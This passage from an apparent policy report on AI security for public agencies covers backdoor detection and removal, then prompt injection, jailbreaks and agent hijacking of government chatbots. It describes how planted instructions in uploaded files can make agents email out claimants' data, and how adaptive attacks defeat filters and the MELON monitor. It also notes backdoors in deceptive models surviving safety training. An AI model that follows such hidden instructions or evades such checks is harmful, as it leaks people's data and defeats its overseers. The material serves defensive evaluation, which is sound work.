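The testers ran detectors from three rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on one another's models. All three rounds involved image classification, yet many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round. Every team needed a lot of extra work to move from images to text or network traffic, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

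Some detectors had also memorised their training models. In the February 2021 round, several early submissions from one team scored very well on the published training models but poorly on the secret test models. Later versions did better on the secret models and worse on the published ones. Scores on the secret test models were not noticeably better than on the models held in reserve, so the testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

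Combining detectors improved the results. For the December 2020 round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy of 0.148. A combination of five of them, with at least one from each team, scored 0.149. Both did better than combining detectors from any single team. An agency that scans a model could therefore benefit from using detectors with different designs.

### Natural trojans and weak backdoors

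A model can learn a shortcut even if no attacker has tampered with it. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker who discovers one may be able to use it like a planted trigger.

The testers searched for clean models that might still have a backdoor by picking out those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. They found 36 among 252 clean models (14 percent) in the sentiment round of March 2021, and one among 108 in the image round of September 2022. The wrongly flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, though not in every round. In the sentiment round, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 data sets in use. The false alarms alone don't show whether the reviews encouraged shortcuts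 or the detectors simply worked poorly on models trained on them.

One of the teams developed a way to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a yellow patch makes a model label ordinary cars as taxis. If the model already uses yellow paint to help tell taxis from other cars, the trigger is probably natural. If the patch works through features unrelated to that difference, somebody may have planted it. The check made several existing scanners 2 to 41 percent more accurate.

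The main results do not cover weak backdoors, which work only some of the time. A backdoored model could enter the language-model round only if every trigger in it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A much lower success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, or when many people use the model. Weak backdoors can also require fewer poisoned examples, and researchers in the programme suspected that such backdoors leave fainter traces.

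A separate experiment suggests that a backdoor's strength isn't the only thing that affects how easily it can be recognised. For each of 40 language models, including some that might not have qualified for the round, researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to recognise when the backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's response directly after the trigger. It was 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text, and within this group stronger backdoors were no easier to recognise. The researchers already knew the triggers, so this was a much easier task than scanning an unknown model.

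### Can a buyer remove a backdoor?

TrojAI also tested ways to repair backdoored models, since discarding an expensive model is undesirable. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. Another method, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its real task, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

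The programme scored repairs by fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair's fidelity is the share of attack success it removes multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. If a repair lowers attack success from 90 to 18 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.947, or about 0.76. For clean models, fidelity is just the share of accuracy kept.

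The best listed method for image classifiers scored 0.97 (0.94 in another passage of the report) and reduced attack success to 7 percent. It corrects the model's internal values each time the model classifies a picture, and was trained on 288 models from an earlier round, half of which had backdoors. A simple pruning method scored 0.52.

Repairs to language models worked much less well. In the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best fidelity is 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so leaving all 21 untouched would have scored 9/21, or 0.43, not far below the best result. One submission cut attack success to about 41 percent, but it also reduced the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options.

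Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In earlier research on deliberately deceptive language models, backdoors survived it, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. According to Reese and colleagues, complete removal remains an unsolved problem, and a buyer still can't be certain that a repaired model is free of backdoors.

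### What a detector's score says about a supplier's model

An AUC of 0.95 measures how well a detector ranked one collection of models, not the probability that a purchased model with a low score is clean. That probability also depends on the alarm threshold and on how common backdoors are among suppliers' models. Nobody knows how common they are there, whereas about half the models in TrojAI had one.

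Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor, most of the models it flags will be clean. A model that passes the scan has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of having a backdoor, but that chance is low mostly because backdoors are assumed to be rare, since it was only 1 percent before the scan.

The 90 percent catch rate would apply only to backdoors like those in the test. The score is most informative if the supplier fine-tuned a small public model and the agency has both the original and similar models known to be clean or backdoored. It is much less informative for a large model of a new design, or for a type of trigger that the detector's developers never tried. An agency that can only send queries to the supplier's service can't use weight analysis, nor can it use most trigger inversion methods,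 because they need gradients that such a service doesn't provide.

Trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger, which is useful whatever the method's average score. The agency can add that pattern to its own photographs and count how many labels change. If the pattern reliably makes the model miss vehicles, the agency has found a weakness to deal with before using the model, whether or not anyone planted it.

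## How are government chatbots and AI agents attacked and tested?

An attacker can make a language model misbehave without tampering with its training, because anything the model reads can act as an instruction. A government chatbot attacked this way can give false or prohibited advice in the government's name, or disclose data such as a person's records or its own hidden instructions. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a database, can use those tools to carry out the attacker's instructions.

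Suppose a benefits office runs an assistant that reads uploaded documents and can send messages. A claimant might get it to write that he needn't declare his savings, and keep the answer as an excuse. Another user might get it to repeat details from a stranger's case. A fraudster who never uses the service might send a claimant a tenancy agreement that contains hidden instructions. When the claimant uploads it, the assistant might follow them and email her file to the fraudster. This last attack is called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.

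Each failure needs its own check. A tester has to compare advice with the current rules, search the output for data that should have stayed secret, and check the tool records for actions the user didn't request. Reading the replies isn't enough, because the assistant may have sent the file and still summarised the tenancy agreement correctly.

Attackers get past safeguards by telling the model to disregard its instructions, presenting a forbidden request as fiction or a technical exercise, or encoding the request so that filters don't detect it. In a crescendo attack, they start with harmless questions and escalate over many messages, building on the model's earlier answers. CyberScoop reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

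### What the tests of GOV.UK Chat found

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and opened it to users of the GOV.UK app in 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks after the chatbot's soft launch in March.

DSIT's public description, *GOV.UK Chat*, explains how the system worked in October 2025. The software rejects any question containing what looks like a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then classifies the question, a search finds relevant passages among about 100,000 pages, and the model uses them to write an answer. Guardrails check the user's text for jailbreaks and the answer for personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, these checks are further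 calls to a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool them too.

Civil servants from across government tried to break the GOV.UK Chat prototype before its first public trial, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team encountered jailbreaking in its own tests and strengthened the guardrails. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later assessed the chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks, as did the testers who carried out its IT Health Check, a security review completed in September 2025. Both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. DSIT does not report the number of attempts or the success rate for either assessment.

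In the pilots with the public, users made 508 jailbreak attempts, and the guardrails stopped all of them, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That is about one attempt for every 52 questions. If the 508 were a random sample of independent attacks, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But they came from whoever joined the pilots, and a determined expert may do better. GDS also doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it relied on the guardrails to find them, the 508 would not include any jailbreaks that the guardrails missed.

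### What harmful-request benchmarks miss

A chatbot can give false advice without any attack. GDS puts the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat at 90 percent and adds that many of the inaccurate answers are incomplete. After the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot told him the scheme has no upper income limit, when the limit is £100,000. Other answers are correct but misleading. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that it told a user that people don't start paying tax at £12,570 a year, which is true only because tax starts one penny above that amount.

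General benchmarks would miss these errors. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used collections, contain requests for things that would be harmful almost anywhere, such as malware. A filter for harmful content would not flag the childcare answer. A grader needs the scheme's current rules to recognise the mistake, and also the person's circumstances to judge the damage. The same is true of a wrong deadline in a visa application.

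These benchmarks count a refusal as a pass, so they also miss legitimate questions that a chatbot wrongly turns away. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) gives the example of a citizen who asks about "controlled substances" in connection with health benefits. It also cites CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of 22,066 questions about public services. The 11 models tested tried to answer almost every question, and their mistakes included wrong advice on welfare eligibility and tax deadlines.

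CitizenQuery-UK uses ordinary questions. An adversarial version could start with questions that have known answers, then add a false premise, a user who keeps insisting, or a misleading passage in a retrieved document. The tester would count how many correct answers became wrong. Lee, Kim and Whang (2025), in *SAIF*, propose a method for generating attack prompts for the public sector but report no test results. When Changi Airport Group in Singapore had its chatbot tested, the difficulties included a lack of standard robustness benchmarks for public-facing chatbots and platform upgrades in the middle of the test, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

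### CivicShield: flagging and blocking

CivicShield, which Patil published in March 2026, is a proposed defence for government chatbots. It has seven layers:

1. signed instructions and access tokens, which limit what a conversation can reach;
2. a filter for known attack phrases, which first undoes simple disguises such as encoded text;
3. a "semantic firewall", which compares a message's meaning with examples of attacks and of government business;
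4. a risk score that builds up over the conversation;
5. a detector for statistically unusual conversations;
6. checks by several different models on high-risk questions;
7. escalation to a human.

The fourth layer is meant to catch attacks in which no single message looks alarming. If a message shows no explicit sign of manipulation or escalation, the score rises by

0.4 × topic drift × similarity to known attacks

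With a drift of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, each message adds 0.08 to the score. Six such messages bring it to 0.48, and a seventh brings it to 0.56, above the 0.5 threshold at which CivicShield can block the conversation.

Patil simulated only layers 2 to 5, in simplified form, and tested them on 1,436 scenarios in thirteen categories. Of these, 716 were attacks and 720 were harmless. The public benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied 516 of the attacks, and Patil generated the other 200. Public benchmarks also supplied 550 of the harmless scenarios, and Patil generated the other 170. Most of those 550 came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

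A flagged message still goes to the chatbot, with extra logging and checks, while a blocked message gets a refusal. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets where Patil reports them.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged or blocked (%) | Blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 716 | 72.9 (69.5–76.0) | 29.3 |
| HarmBench | 416 | 71.2 (66.6–75.3) | 16.8 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 100 | 47.0 (37.5–56.7) | 2.0 |
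| Crescendo, author-written | 40 | 100 (91–100) | 100 |
| Slow drift, author-written | 30 | 100 (89–100) | 100 |
| All harmless scenarios | 720 | 13.8 (11.4–16.5) | 2.9 (1.9–4.4) |
| XSTest | 450 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Government conversations, author-written | 150 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The headline detection rate of 72.9 percent includes 312 attacks that the system flagged but let through to the chatbot. Patil argues that flagging is the relevant measure because a flag activates the model checks and human oversight in layers 6 and 7. The simulation didn't include those layers, so it can't show how many of the 312 they would stop.

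The perfect scores against gradual attacks come entirely from conversations that Patil wrote. Where a comparison with public data is possible, Patil's own cases were easier to detect. The layers detected 70.0 percent of the attacks Patil wrote in the style of JailbreakBench and 47.0 percent of the actual JailbreakBench attacks. Patil wrote only 20 imitations, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Patil accepts that self-written tests overstate detection.

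The overall false-block rate of 2.9 percent is also misleading for a public service. All 21 false blocks occurred in the 150 conversations about government services, which most resemble real use, and none in the single messages from XSTest and JailbreakBench. About one in seven of the government-service conversations was therefore wrongly blocked. Ordinary citizens might be blocked less often, because Patil put security-related messages into 40 percent of these conversations.

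The semantic firewall measures similarity to example attacks that mostly concern hacking and stolen data. As expected, the layers detected all ten JailbreakBench requests about malware and hacking, but only four of ten about fraud and deception and two of ten in the "expert advice" category. A benefits or tax office would need much better coverage of fraud and advice.

Most of the simulation tested the filters without a chatbot behind them. Patil sent 30 of the 194 attacks that the layers had missed to TinyLlama, a very small language model, which complied with 26. From this, Patil estimates an overall attack success rate of 23.5 percent, assuming that all 312 flagged attacks were stopped. A larger model would probably refuse more of the requests. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could rephrase a message after each refusal. CivicShield has not yet been tested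 with citizens, agency staff or attackers who adapt to its responses.

### Getting a chatbot to disclose a secret

Singapore's public bodies have described how they test their chatbots, but attack success rates are hard to find. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes how a health chatbot was tested with 14 attack methods, including attempts to get unsafe advice on self-medication. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) covers an assistant that lets staff at a public-safety agency ask questions about uploaded data. According to its *What is Responsible AI?*, the government's technology agency, GovTech, has a testing tool called Litmus and a guardrail tool called Sentinel.

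Better figures exist for simulated applications. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to extract hidden text from seven applications. They attacked each one in English and in a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Malay. The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

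| Method | English (%) | Regional languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind differences in language or dialect | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Using unusual characters or encodings | 21.6 | 52.5 |
| Appealing to authority or social norms | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| Presenting the request as a different task | 46.3 | 47.3 |

The clearest difference is in the second row. A filter that recognises a protected word in English may miss an encoded or respelled version in Khmer or Thai, so an agency that serves people in several languages can't rely on an English test. Attack methods that worked in one language didn't always work in another. Vietnamese participants finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but had no comparable success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages.

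Participants faced the same seven challenges in both languages, which weakens the comparison because what they learned in one could help them in the other. In one of IMDA's examples, an English request failed and a Khmer request succeeded, but IMDA acknowledges that the Khmer request was also better disguised. The rates are weak evidence about a real service, because the organisers had put a secret within reach of each application and trained the participants to find it. GOV.UK Chat reduces the risk of leaks by keeping pages likely to contain personal data out of its search database.

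An agent with such access can leak data even when nobody attacks it. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes how South Korea and Singapore tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents completed their tasks but mishandled data, according to a summary accompanying Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task would count these runs as successes.

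### Hijacking an agent

AgentDojo, developed at ETH Zurich, tests agents against indirect prompt injection in four simulated work environments: office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in data that the agent will read. In one Slack example from UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, the user wants the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, while an attacker might want it to copy the messages from every channel to an outside website. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

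In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which used AgentDojo to test agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model, from October 2024, had been among the most resistant to the benchmark's existing attacks. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AISI designed new attacks on some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agency's setup.

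The researchers also added more damaging goals to the benchmark, such as running a program from an untrusted address, stealing a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails. They frequently got the agent to pursue these goals. Success varied widely between goals, which an average can hide. Two agents could have the same average attack success rate, but one that often steals files for an attacker would be far more dangerous to a tax office than one that often sends a harmless email.

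For five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts. If every attempt had independently had the same 57 percent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100 percent, so repetition must have helped much less on some tasks than on others. An agency should therefore check the results for each task before deciding whether limiting the number of attempts would protect it.

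Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet can still be hijacked. About a year later, CAISI helped analyse a public competition run by the company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. Each model faced more than 19,000 attempts on average, so this result alone doesn't show that the models are easy to hijack.

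The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and a more capable model wasn't always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a publicly available robust model, then try it on an agency's less robust one. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models.

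Hidden instructions can also affect a chatbot that has no tools but searches documents before it answers. Patil cites an attack that manipulated commercial models up to 90 percent of the time with five malicious documents in a collection of a million. GOV.UK Chat is less exposed because it searches only official guidance, so an attacker would have to get text published on GOV.UK. An assistant that reads the open web or citizens' uploads lacks this protection.

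Governments have started testing agents on their own work. In August 2025, Singapore and Google began a four-month trial of agents for public-sector tasks, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* names indirect prompt injection as the most prominent cybersecurity risk to emerge from the trial. In Britain, GDS is experimenting with agents that would act on a user's behalf. The 508 failed attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat are a poor guide to how such an agent would perform, because that chatbot could only answer questions.

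## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. Someone who learns that a chatbot's filter blocks certain phrases will avoid them, and someone who learns that a liveness detector looks for the edge of a tablet will hold the tablet closer to the camera. Some defences lose little effectiveness against adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse image classifier, for example, lost only about two points of robust accuracy to an attack adapted to it. Many others that had stopped nearly every attack stopped almost none once attackers adapted.

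### Training on attacked examples

Talluri credits the standard version of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked records, to Madry and colleagues. It puts one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise, over *θ*, the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

Here *θ* stands for the parameters of the model *f*. For each training record, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches within the budget for the change *δ* that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed records, and the attack runs again on the adjusted model.

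For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact answer. The invented fraud score from earlier was *z* = 0.9*a* − 0.6*b* + 1.2*c* − 0.5, where *a* is the amount claimed, *b* the time since registration and *c* the number of claims that share a bank account. A fraudster with budget *ε* can lower *z* by at most (0.9 + 0.6 + 1.2)*ε*, or 2.7*ε*, so adversarial training favours smaller weights. If he can't change *c*, he can lower *z* by at most 1.5*ε*, and training will tend to shift weight from *a* and *b* to *c*. But *a* and *b* also help to identify fraudsters who don't try to hide, so the model may become less accurate on ordinary claims.

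That drawback affects honest users, and Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers showed the same trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two networks of different sizes with a setting that controls that trade-off. In both, raising the setting increased accuracy under attack and reduced ordinary accuracy.

The agency also needs more computing power for adversarial training. Each step of the inner attack takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The model may also need to be much larger, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns increases this ratio even further.

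An attacker facing an adversarially trained model will look for a kind of change that the model wasn't trained on. If it was trained only against faint changes to every pixel, for example, the attacker might use a printed patch. Dai and colleagues added new attacks to the training over time. According to Talluri, this helped models stay robust against the older attacks but didn't guarantee robustness against types left out of the training.

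The attacks used in training also have to be updated as the model changes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three defences that had trained language models on attacks prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against each. They note that work on image models had already led to the same conclusion.

### What a certificate guarantees

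A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, obtains this proof by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, classifying each copy and returning the most common label.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the picture by an L2 distance *r*, that probability falls to no less than

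Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority while this value is above one half, which is true for every *r* below

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Because *p* is unknown, the software calculates a lower limit for it from the votes. Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9 percent confidence, *p* is then at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, and *R* is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. The 99.9 percent confidence means that the random draw of noise has at most a 0.1 percent chance of making the procedure certify too large a distance.

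This certificate requires classifying one picture 1,000 times, and classifying it 10,000 times would raise *R* only to 0.80. Adding more noise would increase *R* faster, but the noise would make pictures harder to recognise, so the model would make more mistakes with honest users. If the votes are too evenly split, the user gets no certificate.

Even a certified distance of 0.62 is tiny compared with the change a physical attack makes to an image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. A mask changes thousands of pixels, so an image of someone wearing one is far outside the guarantee.

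The certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the input will not change the answer, which may be wrong. If a model accepts a forged payslip as genuine, the software can certify that result, because slightly altered copies of the forgery would pass too. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this, the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. An attacker can change a picture by more than the certified distance, in a way that people hardly notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer with its own mathematically valid certificate.

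Other certificates rely on programs that verify a network's behaviour, and those programs can contain errors. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers.

### Cleaning, detecting and rationing inputs

An agency can leave the model unchanged and process inputs before they reach it. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Early tests were encouraging, but they used incorrect gradients for the cleaning step and too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the defence collapsed, even in versions that cleaned a picture several times and took a majority vote. To attack this defence, the attacker must also calculate the gradient through the cleaning step and average over many draws. The cleaning delays every honest user and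 may remove details that the classifier needs.

A detector rejects inputs that look suspicious and leaves the rest unchanged. *Attack as Defense* (2021) presents one for pictures. It relies on the observation that an attacked picture usually lies close to a decision boundary, so a second attack can easily change its label again. Its developers expected attackers to respond by pushing the picture further past the boundary. They found that this could work but required much larger changes, which a second detector might catch. Larger changes are a problem for an attacker who needs them to be invisible, but less so for a forger, whose changes can be visible as long as the document looks genuine.

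Detectors for language models have done badly against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that look for prompt injection, and gave their attack program each filter's verdict and confidence score. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the filters and 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real ones. The filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences in the study.

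An agency can make this search harder by hiding the score and giving every refusal the same wording. But an attacker could practise on a copy of any of the four filters except Google's Model Armor, which is proprietary.

Query limits also restrict that practice, but how much they help depends on the attack. GCG, an automated search for a short string to add to a forbidden request, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each). PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request to another, needs about 20, and Talluri gives its success rate as 60 to 80 percent. Robey reports that, on average, a successful PAIR jailbreak takes 34 seconds and costs about three US cents. Those figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may take more attempts, though all 13 models in the later Gray Swan competition failed at least once.

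A limit of 1,000 messages a day would therefore stop GCG but not PAIR. A limit of ten a day might stop PAIR, but it would also cut off a citizen with a complicated question. An attacker can get around such limits by opening more accounts, or by developing the attack on another model and submitting only the result. A charity adviser who files claims for 40 clients has no similar way around a limit on claims from one computer.

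### Three rounds of broken defences

A defence can disrupt an attack program without making the model harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that misdirected or stopped the attack.

Suppose an agency rounds the amount claimed to the nearest £100 before scoring a claim. A small change in the amount usually makes no difference to the score, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the amount. This is an example of a shattered gradient. But lowering the claim by £100 still lowers the score. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then follow the gradient until the rounded amount changes. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker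 can average the gradient over many draws. If a defence processes the input so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker can rewrite the calculation to avoid the repetition.

The 2018 work led to a checklist of five warning signs, and it became common to treat a defence with none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

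By 2020, developers were testing their own new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 such defences they examined from leading conferences. The developers had tested in good faith, but their tests were incomplete. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence.

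Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. The table gives the share of test cases in which the adapted attack succeeded.

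| Type of defence | Defences tested | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95 for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100 |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90 for three, 71 for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | MELON | 95 |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

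Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret lowered the success rate of attacks by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still worked. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions, because they must then come from hidden instructions. An attack program with no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. One with information about how MELON worked soon produced instructions that took effect only in the first run, and it succeeded 95 percent of the time.

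More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Collectively, they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. A supplier that tests only with automated attacks could miss weaknesses that people would find.

These success rates don't predict how often a fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, and didn't study how much effort it took. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 percent doesn't show that it is the best of the 12.

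### Why a fixed benchmark misses this

The attacks in a fixed benchmark are older than the defence under test. They were designed to beat earlier systems, and the developers of the new defence may have used them in its design. In an extreme case, a filter that blocked only exact copies of a benchmark's 500 prompts would score 100 percent but stop no other attacks.

Real defences are less crude, but the gap between their results against ready-made and adaptive attacks can be nearly as large. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the text so that the model can tell instructions from data, let through as few as 1 percent of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, the agent-hijacking benchmark, but an adaptive search on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Testing more ready-made prompts would have made the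 low figures more precise, but it would not have shown how well the defences resist adaptive attacks.

A supplier's score on a fixed set of known attacks can show that a defence is broken, but a good score shows only that those attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They argue that the strongest support an evaluation can give a defence is to try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

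### Has NIST proved that guardrails must fail?

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the first author of its classification of attacks, argues that this cycle can never end. In June 2026, NIST announced his result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published it in the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The preprint, Vassilev (2025), starts from these premises:

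1. Guardrails are computations. They accept a statement only if they can verify a proof of it.
2. Prompts can be of any length, and the system has unlimited computing power.
3. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the guardrails verified the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20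 bits when *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, so its output would contradict the verified statement. For such an *n*, the guardrails can therefore never verify the statement for any *x*, even when it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this inference is open to question. The guardrails in the proof can't verify a certain statement about the length of programs. A filter can still block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the preprint defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. A filter that blocks everything lets no attack through, so a proof that rules out a perfect filter has to require that the filter let acceptable prompts pass.

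*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), includes that requirement. They examine what results of this kind establish, though not in reply to Vassilev. Their guard reads a model's output, and they assume that the model could produce any finite text. A guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one then exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against all programs that would ever take a harmful action when run, because it would have to predict what any program will do. Under a rule like that, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

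Real systems limit the length of text. Vassilev has a second theorem for that case, but a length limit makes the number of forbidden texts finite, so a filter that stored them all would be perfect. Amer and colleagues make this point about outputs, and it applies to prompts too. Nobody could build such a filter by listing every forbidden text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Vassilev is right that no organisation can test every prompt that fits into a modern system.

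Neither argument gives the number of attempts an attacker will need. Vassilev notes that his proof contains no recipe for finding a prompt that works, and Amer and colleagues stress that theirs sets no minimum for a guard's average error in ordinary use. The expected loss from attackers depends on quantities that an agency has to estimate. It is at least

*α* × *σ* × *λ*

per use, where *α* is the share of uses that are attacks, *σ* now stands for an attack's chance of success, and *λ* is the smallest loss from a successful one. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 5 percent of attacks succeed and each success costs at least £2,000, the loss is at least 10p per use, or £100,000 over a million uses.

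Vassilev's practical advice is sound even if the proof is wrong. He recommends that organisations keep looking for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage when an attack gets through. The aim is to make a working attack require more resources than attackers have.

### Layers that fail separately

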